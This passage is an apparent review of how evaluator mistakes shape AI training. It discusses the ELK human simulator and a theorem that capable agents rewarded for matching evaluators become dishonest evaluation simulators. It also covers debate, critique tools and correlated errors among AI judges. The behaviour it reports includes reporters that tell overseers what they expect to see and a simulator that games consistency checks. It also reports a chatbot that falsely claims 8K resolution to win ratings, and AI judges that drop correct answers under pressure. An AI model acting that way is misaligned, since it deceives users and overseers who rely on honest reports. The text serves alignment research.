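where α is the acceptable chance of error and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With βδ at 0.2, as in the 55% examples, and α at 5%, this requires at least 82 labels. Halving the attention raises the minimum to about 324. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough.

### Traces in votes and response times

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

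Of the variation in the logits, 4.2% came from cycles, so no set of scores could account for it. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The simulated sets had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and 5% of them exceeded 3.5%. Under that model, the probability of a share of at least 4.2% was 0.8%.

This is good evidence that one score per model doesn't fully explain the votes, but the discrepancy is tiny. The best-fitting scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. The result also weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side. Each model's record combines many prompts and voters, which can create cycles without any lapse of attention. The study doesn't show that uneven attention caused the cycles, or that it put any model in the wrong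 place in the ranking.

Developers can record more than labels, and Xing's other study offers a partial solution. It reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was to the target than the other. They also recorded how long each choice took and where people looked.

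Each step in the gap raised the logit by between 0.45 and 2.70, depending on the evaluator, so β varied sixfold. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the logit for choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in quality. This resembles a default, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

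Xing proposes that developers record response times to help distinguish close pairs from pairs with hidden differences. This is easy to do and worth trying, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The bars differed by amounts that people could see if they looked, and no trial contained a large difference that was hard to notice. Someone who misses the mistake in a polished answer has little reason to hesitate. Response times therefore seem more promising for explaining a 55% vote than for detecting when a confident majority is wrong.

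### The human simulator

A learner cannot tell values from errors from judgements alone, and a capable AI system may also have a reason to reproduce the errors. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would keep the diamond safe, and others would replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, even if a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

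The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They use cases simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in harder cases. Two very different reporters could result:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor represents about the vault and puts it into human terms.
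- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

If the people who labelled the training data made no mistakes, both reporters score equally well. If they made systematic mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces them.

The example from the first section shows that the kind of error matters as well as the error rate. When 30% of the labels are flipped at random, an honest reporter, which always identifies the correct answer, agrees with 70% of them. A simulator can do no better, because the flips can't be predicted from the pairs. In the hidden-mistake dataset, 30% of the labels are also wrong, so the honest reporter again agrees with 70%. But a simulator that predicts when evaluators will be fooled agrees with 90%, so training on those labels favours the simulator.

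Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about mistakes in the data. They suggest penalising a reporter only when a person is sure that its answer is worse than an alternative. They also suggest training on fewer examples. If 10,000 are enough to produce an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. Ordinary preference data have a far higher error rate, though this limit would apply only to confident mistakes.

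They worry more about how to favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data equally well. A developer could penalise slow reporters, since simulating a person's reasoning takes time. But if the predictor's model of the world is far more detailed than a person's, translating it might take even longer.

A developer could also check whether the reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose the AI system takes an action that makes tampering 49% likely, and a person sees the action but doesn't understand its effect. The diamond stays safe 1% of the time, so it looks safe on video about 50% of the time. To account for this, the human simulator reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%. It hardly ever reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. This negative correlation would distinguish it from the direct translator,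 which treats the two events as independent. Christiano and colleagues then describe how a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to pass the check.

None of their proposed penalties works in every case they can imagine, which is the standard they set for a solution. For practical use, they suggest training many different reporters and treating an action as suspicious if even one reports tampering. They think this could make systems significantly safer.

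### When a capable system must simulate its evaluator

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this choice in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how facts, observations, decisions and rewards affect one another. An agent answers a question about some fact and receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer it expects the evaluator to believe. Evaluation simulators include human simulators and systems that imitate an automated evaluator.

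Theorem 5.1 concerns learnable mistakes, which are cases where, given everything the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward, including when conditions in its environment change. If learnable mistakes occur during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.

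In the proof, the agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator, so when the evaluator gets a question wrong, the highest-reward answer is also wrong. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent which performs optimally under enough changes to its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. The agent therefore gives the wrong answer to these questions even though it has learned the right one.

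The second step assumes that what the agent observes is enough to determine the truth, that its answers do not affect the facts they are about, and that the best policy changes under at least some changes in the environment. The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, which leaves out exceptional cases. Throughout the paper, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes.

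With two possible answers, an agent can learn an evaluator's mistake only if the evaluator is wrong more than half the time on questions that look the same to the agent. Flips reverse a majority at the same threshold, so the hidden mistakes reach it but random flips at a rate of 30% don't.

The theorem defines capability as success at matching the evaluator, which makes it less surprising than it sounds. A system that falls short of the maximum reward might still be honest. The theorem wouldn't apply if developers removed the misjudged questions from training or stopped rewarding agreement on them. Belief-aware learning is meant to stop rewarding that agreement, but the results of Armstrong and Mindermann and of Xing show that labels alone don't contain enough information to do so.

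Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label simple programs perfectly but miss a subtle fault in code designed to hide it. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator then behave identically in training. If the training method selects agents only by their performance there, it may produce either one.

This shows that a risk exists, but not how large it is. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent if, for all its developers know, it could produce either agent, but in practice training may strongly favour one of them. The weak-to-strong experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how easily a system can copy its evaluator.

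A developer could avoid the conclusion of Theorem 5.2 with an evaluator who never errs under any conditions, which is unrealistic, or with a method that has a known preference for honest agents. Behaviour in training cannot supply that preference, because the two agents behave the same way. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting part of the feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, but they don't offer or test a way to do this.

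## The case for improving the feedback instead of the error model

If labels alone cannot separate values from errors, developers can try to collect labels with fewer errors. OpenAI did this for the robot hand when it added white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, instead of modelling how they misjudge it.

Improving evaluators' judgements has a practical advantage over improving the error model, because it doesn't require knowing in advance which mistakes evaluators make or why. It also leaves a capable agent fewer mistakes to learn and reproduce.

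Better feedback is hard to get because good judgements take time, expertise or information that evaluators often lack. Developers can wait to judge an output until its consequences are clear, check a small sample very carefully, or help evaluators find mistakes.

### Judging after the consequences

Someone who asks a shopping chatbot for a television with 8K resolution can rate the conversation immediately, but won't know whether the advice was good until the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that immediate ratings reward chatbots for raising expectations. An immediate rating depends on the outcome the user predicts, and the chatbot's words influence that prediction. If the user waits until the television arrives, the rating can reflect the actual outcome.

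Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems, so the researchers simulate them:

1. A user asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a full table of their features, but the user cannot.
2. The user chooses a product or decides not to buy.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the user's requirement.
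4. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares two such interactions, and the developer trains the chatbot on these labels in the usual way.

The simulation does not have to be perfect. It works out the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. But a consistent error would still do harm. If the simulation overrates a certain brand, for example, the chatbot could learn to recommend that brand.

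In the main experiments, a large language model served as both the evaluator and the simulator, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. True utility was 0 if the user bought nothing, −1 if the purchase failed the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid. When a chatbot trained on immediate judgements, its satisfaction ratings rose while true utility fell below zero. In one case it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

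The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
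| Judgements with simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, but one gave much worse advice. This is good evidence that hindsight helps in tasks like this one, even though the training labels came from a simulated evaluator. The study was less able to detect excessive caution. People who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase could still get a good second rating.

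Delayed judgement should work best when mistakes soon become visible. In the earlier CUDA example, a user would discover the hidden failure when they tried to run a program that needs CUDA. But a subtle security flaw might cause no trouble for years, and a simulator could show the damage only if it modelled the flaw. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complex chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

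### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

Developers can also measure the error in their labels directly. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large set of cheap labels with a small sample of items that have both a cheap label and a trusted one:

corrected mean = mean cheap label in the large set + mean of (trusted − cheap) in the small sample

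The second term estimates the systematic error without explaining it. If the large set has N items and the small sample has n, the standard error is

√(variance of cheap labels / N + variance of (trusted − cheap) / n)

Suppose a developer wants to know how often polished answers are better than plain ones. Ordinary evaluators label 10,000 pairs and favour the polished answer in 70% of them, with a standard error of only 0.5 percentage points. Experts then check a separate random sample of 200 pairs that ordinary evaluators have also labelled. In 56 of these pairs, the ordinary evaluators favoured the polished answer and the experts favoured the plain one, while in 4 the reverse was true.

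If a vote for the polished answer counts as 1 and a vote for the plain answer as 0, the mean difference is (4 − 56)/200 = −0.26. The corrected estimate is therefore 70% − 26% = 44%, which reverses the majority. The variance of the differences is 60/200 − 0.26² = 0.232, so the standard error is

√(0.21/10,000 + 0.232/200) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The experts' 200 labels alone would have given a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 10,000 cheap labels added almost no precision. The cheap labels would be much more useful if they were usually right. If they disagreed with the experts' labels only 10 times, 9 in one direction and 1 in the other, the estimate would be 66% with a standard error of 1.6 points. Matching that precision with expert labels alone would take about 850.

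The method can therefore correct very bad labels, but doing so saves little expert work. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a related proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

### Dividing the budget and training on both

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many trusted labels to buy. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice for questions with two possible answers. They priced a correct label at $1 and a label from a small, error-prone language model at $0.10. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones.

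The best mix shifted from cheap labels to correct ones as the budget grew. With $65, buying only cheap labels worked best, and the trained model reached 70% accuracy. With $257, the best mix was nine in ten cheap labels, which gave 77% accuracy. With $1,025, it was three in ten, which gave 82%. With $4,097, buying only correct labels worked best and gave 87%.

Cheap labels help at first because they are right often enough to improve the model. Once the model has learned what it can from them, correct labels are worth their higher price. Larger models seemed to need fewer correct labels, though the evidence was weak. The experiments used standard tasks with known answers, so a correct label was always available at the stated price.

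ABC-Align uses the trusted labels as a continuing check on the cheap ones, instead of saving them for a second stage. It corrects the gradient, which is the direction in which each training step changes the model. Earlier prediction-powered methods kept the gradient unbiased, but Frankel and colleagues prove that this generally leaves random error that more cheap labels cannot remove. They therefore apply only part of the correction. If a is the weight on the correction, a share 1 − a of the systematic error remains. With abundant cheap labels, the best weight for a single step is

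a = B²/(B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the systematic error in the gradient, n is the number of trusted labels in the step, and S is the variation in the trusted gradient that the cheap labels can't predict. Let S be 1 and n be 100. If B is 0.05, the best weight is 0.2, so most of the systematic error stays. If B is 0.5, the weight rises to 0.96.

Accepting some systematic error to reduce random error is sensible for one step but riskier over many, because random errors partly cancel from step to step and systematic errors may not. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that gradually removes the remaining systematic error.

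Their main experiments with reward models flipped labels at random, which tests resistance to noise. A more relevant experiment took cheap labels from other reward models, which disagreed with people mostly about style, such as length and formatting. Only 5% of pairs had a trusted label. The table shows how often the trained reward model agreed with human preferences on new pairs.

| Source of cheap labels | Its agreement with people | Trusted labels only | Both kinds pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
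|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, by 3 to 7 points. Its lead in the last row is odd because labels that agree with people only half the time should contain no useful information about their preferences. Some of the improvement may come from steadier training rather than the cheap labels.

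The trusted labels in this experiment were ordinary human preferences, so the results show that the method can correct an AI labeller's departures from human judgement. The experiment didn't test it on mistakes that people make. Another experiment came closer by using verified answers to school mathematics problems as the trusted signal, although such answers are unusually easy to verify. ABC-Align reached 72.1% accuracy with verification on 5% of the problems, and beat the unbiased correction by 1.5 to 2 points across the different shares of verified problems.

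### Helping evaluators find mistakes

When trusted labels are too expensive, developers can try to make ordinary evaluators more reliable, for example by showing them critiques that another model has written. The best-known example is CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for mistakes in other models' work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) notes that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

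In trials at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences from its Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups, then analysed the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

Search results and quoted evidence worked best. They raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided evaluators when it was wrong. Overall, this fuller help did not significantly improve accuracy.

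An assistant can therefore introduce correlated errors of its own, because the same wrong verdict pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction.

With practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. By then, showing evidence no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full output with its confidence score reduced accuracy.

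Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance on more varied tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On questions where an AI model was unsure, they showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Average accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. People sometimes used wrong suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions.

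The researchers also tried splitting questions into smaller parts, which helped with some reading and search tasks but not with detecting deception. In one kind of failure, the model divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

Reading arguments for both sides might make people less willing to accept the first plausible answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions and a language model whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting its initial answers. The half who had first read arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but the overall benefit was not significant.

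In a second study, participants researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, including when the model had told them how to check its claims. More time and a search engine are evidently not enough to remove the error.

Debate is a more structured version of two-sided help, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve in a comparison group where a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was not always the right one.

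The accuracy of the groups' combined votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. This suggests that debate can move some majorities from the wrong answer to the right one, although many remained wrong.

Debate was less dependable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who replace human evaluators with AI models therefore can't assume that debate will improve accuracy.

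Results from professional settings are also mixed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court judgements with AI help gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. But in *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors researchers planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

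Even with this kind of help, evaluators may miss deception if they see only an agent's final result. Li and colleagues, who criticized hand-specified beliefs, propose training a monitor to search the agent's whole record for deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for each deception the verifier confirms.

### When the hard cases have no trusted labels

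All of these methods need better judgement than the original evaluator's, which is hardest to find where evaluators make the most mistakes. Mallen and Belrose give the example of code with a subtle security flaw. Labelling it correctly would be extremely expensive, especially if the flaw were unlike any that experts had seen.

Prediction-powered correction also assumes that the trusted sample comes from the same population as the cheap labels. Experts may label only the items they can check, which breaks this assumption. In the earlier hidden-mistake dataset, cheap labels favour the correct answer in 90% of pairs with visible mistakes, 10% of pairs with hidden ones, and 70% overall. In a random trusted sample, the labels would always favour the correct answer, so the correction would add the missing 30 points.

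If experts could instead label only the pairs with visible mistakes, they would find an error of 10 points and raise the overall estimate from 70% to 80%. With 200 trusted labels and 10,000 cheap ones, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the estimate would look precise even though the true figure is 100%. Applying the same correction to the hidden-mistake pairs would raise the correct answer's share from 10% to 20%. A reward model fitted to that share would still score the wrong answer higher, by a margin of 1.4 instead of 2.2.

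Knowing which items need expert attention would help. Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the questions on which their partly trained model was least certain, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with the $257 budget. In the Google DeepMind trials, the AI alone was 87.7% accurate. When people judged only the sentences on which it was unsure, the combined accuracy was 89.3%, and showing those people evidence raised it to 91.3%.

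A model can be confidently wrong about the same polished answers that fool people. On the deception tasks that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues studied, the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. Across all their tasks, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have raised accuracy by only 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone.

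Researchers could get some trusted labels for hidden mistakes by planting the mistakes themselves, as in the study of teaching videos. They would then know the right answer without having to find the error. This seems useful for testing both evaluators and corrections, but it would not cover kinds of mistakes the researchers hadn't thought of.

Improvements in the help given to evaluators may also fail to keep pace with improvements in AI systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared supervision methods across four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability between the supervisor and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

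## Do real evaluators err towards plausible answers?

Developers choosing between these approaches need to know how much of real evaluators' error is random and how much favours wrong answers that look right.

Showing that evaluators make mistakes is easier than showing which kinds of answers those mistakes favor. Someone who gives the same answer a high score one day and a low score the next is inconsistent, but that could be pure noise. A preference for flattering answers is a bias, but it isn't necessarily a preference for falsehoods, because a flattering answer can be true. To demonstrate a preference for plausible falsehoods, a researcher has to know which answers are correct and compare answers that differ in how correct they look.

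### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came close to this design. They had language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously or in some other style. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals to answer.

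| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought assertive outputs had the fewest factual errors, but the researchers found the most in them. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive outputs, compared with 57% in cautious ones. Ordinary carelessness would have lowered the catch rate by about the same amount in every style, so the gap is good evidence of correlated error.

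The exact rates are less certain, because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style and don't consider their own judgements strictly unbiased. Marking errors in individual outputs, as the crowdworkers did, is also different from choosing between two. A separate group scored the outputs for overall quality, and more assertive outputs tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), but this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

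An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how style could affect judgements of fact. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that answered a different question. In over 97% of these cases the crowdworkers rated it below the other output, so they were clearly paying attention. But they also marked the mismatched outputs as less factual, although showing a text with the wrong question doesn't make its facts less true. They may have formed a general impression of each output first and judged the details to fit.

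### Convincing agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested how people choose between a truth and a persuasive falsehood. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception, a language model wrote one paragraph that corrected it and explained why it was wrong, and another that argued for it. To make the false paragraph convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair without looking anything up, which gave 1,330 comparisons.

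People mostly chose the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. They were judging a reply to somebody else, so their wrong choices were probably due more to plausibility than to flattery.

The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 made similar errors. It usually favoured the explained corrections, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the false paragraph 45% of the time. When the correction was a single sentence such as "I don't think that's right", it did so 95% of the time. The 95% figure is less worrying than it looks, because such a correction gives the reader almost no information.

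The experiment was deliberately hard for evaluators because it used falsehoods that were the best of 4,096 attempts, and few ordinary falsehoods are selected that heavily. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the claims they treated as misconceptions may be true.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

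Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a mistake, so later researchers considered whether the user's claim was valid. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in HH-RLHF and two other datasets, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data therefore seem to reward unjustified agreement in some cases, but not consistently.

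Both 2023 experiments used models that are now far out of date. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, and their remaining errors may be harder for evaluators to catch.

### Mistakes that take understanding to spot

In a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error to compare.

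Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of conceptual errors, which took an understanding of the rules for what counts as a valid figure to spot, so most people accepted the wrong answer. If everyone judged independently with the same chance of success, a majority vote of five people would catch 96% of the spelling errors but only 18% of the conceptual ones.

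Participants made the opposite mistake on one table. The suggested figure was correct, but to see why, they needed to know about two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted it, so people weren't just deferring to the AI system. They seem to have judged by what looked right, which led them to reject a correct answer as well as accept wrong ones.

This is the clearest evidence that a majority of evaluators can be wrong when the mistake is hard to see, but only four of the seven tables that counted towards the results contained a planted error. Participants also checked one answer at a time, as in the Hosking study.

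A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, so greater effort or motivation might not have helped much. People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures, and those who were sceptical of it were more accurate overall. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones, and overall accuracy stayed between 66% and 68%.

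These studies could count mistakes because the questions had factual answers. In other areas, even experts may not provide a clear standard. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts each made 1,050 judgements of supportive conversations. The experts mostly agreed, but the researchers considered the remaining disagreements reasonable and advised against treating expert judgements as ground truth. If ordinary evaluators disagree with experts on such questions, the gap could be a difference in taste rather than a mistake.

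### People who contradict themselves

Much of the recent evidence concerns inconsistency. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these cases. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

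The researchers also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 71% of ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. People did better when one request was more harmful than the other, with only 8% of ratings clearly in the wrong order.

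Ghafouri and colleagues argue that contradictions like these don't average out, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

The result shows that developers' choice of raters matters a great deal, but it doesn't establish a bias towards leniency. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, random answers average 50. If careful raters would give a request 80, someone who answers carefully except for a random quarter of the time will average 72.5. Careless raters would then look lenient without having lenient views. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will also look very consistent, whether or not the ratings are sensible. The dataset has no correct harm ratings, so it can't show whether people prefer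 plausible falsehoods. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

Another experiment tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, 20 times each. On four of each person's trials, Wu then presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why they chose it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps.

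People's explanations give only mixed evidence that they have no real preferences. In 21% of the swaps, the explanation clearly drew on the response the person had rejected. In 35% it still fitted the response they had originally chosen, and in most of the rest it was too vague to tell. Some people may have remembered their choice without noticing the swap, or noticed the swap without complaining.

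The swap also came after participants had made their choice, so it doesn't show that the original choice was wrong. Participants' choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. This finding is more relevant and suggests a lot of disagreement, but the disagreement could be random. Similarly, the cycles in Chatbot Arena votes show a pattern but not a preference for wrong answers.

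### When evaluators share mistakes

Adding evaluators helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each evaluator's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two evaluators have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n judgements is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. With ρ = 0.2, the variance never falls below 0.2σ², which is what five independent evaluators would achieve. In general, n evaluators are worth

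n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table gives this effective number for panels of different sizes.

| Correlation between evaluators' errors | 3 evaluators | 10 evaluators | 100 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A constant bias is worse still, because adding evaluators doesn't reduce it. If every evaluator overrates every polished answer by the same amount, their average is wrong by that amount. When all the answers are equally polished, this bias doesn't affect ρ, which measures only whether errors rise and fall together around their averages. The evaluators' errors can therefore look independent despite the shared bias.

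Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that evaluators who work under stress or often read distressing material may come to share a bias towards responses that offer immediate comfort. In one of their illustrations, these conditions affect 20% of labels and raise the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. This raises the comforting response's overall vote share by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, regardless of the number of evaluators.

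The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and its figures are invented. According to the paper, nobody has directly measured how strongly preference labelers' errors correlate within a workforce. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and the paper offers no direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference labels.

### Shared errors among AI judges

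Researchers have measured shared errors much more thoroughly in AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each) on 1,133 RewardBench pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. But their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues did not find the cause, though further training on preferences did not increase the correlation in the smaller models they tested.

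A panel's accuracy depends on more than its judges' independence, however. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern in nine somewhat older models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Together they were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous cases.

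Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels across this task and two similar ones. This suggests that people share fewer errors than AI models do, but the comparison favours people. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct. If several models avoided that mistake, they would have appeared to share an error.

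None of these results shows that AI judges lean towards plausible answers in particular. Wu found a bias with a clearer direction, towards agreeing with whoever is speaking. AI judges chose which of two responses was better, and the experimenter then told them that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The median of the 13 models changed its answer 91% of the time. Most of the models corrected the experimenter almost every time when told calmly, but falsely, that they had picked the other response, so they evidently knew what they had chosen and gave it up under pressure.

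### What the usual checks miss

Developers often measure how much evaluators agree, and sometimes keep only the pairs with high agreement. But evaluators can agree with each other and still be wrong. The two datasets from the first section show how misleading agreement can be, even if evaluators judge each pair separately.

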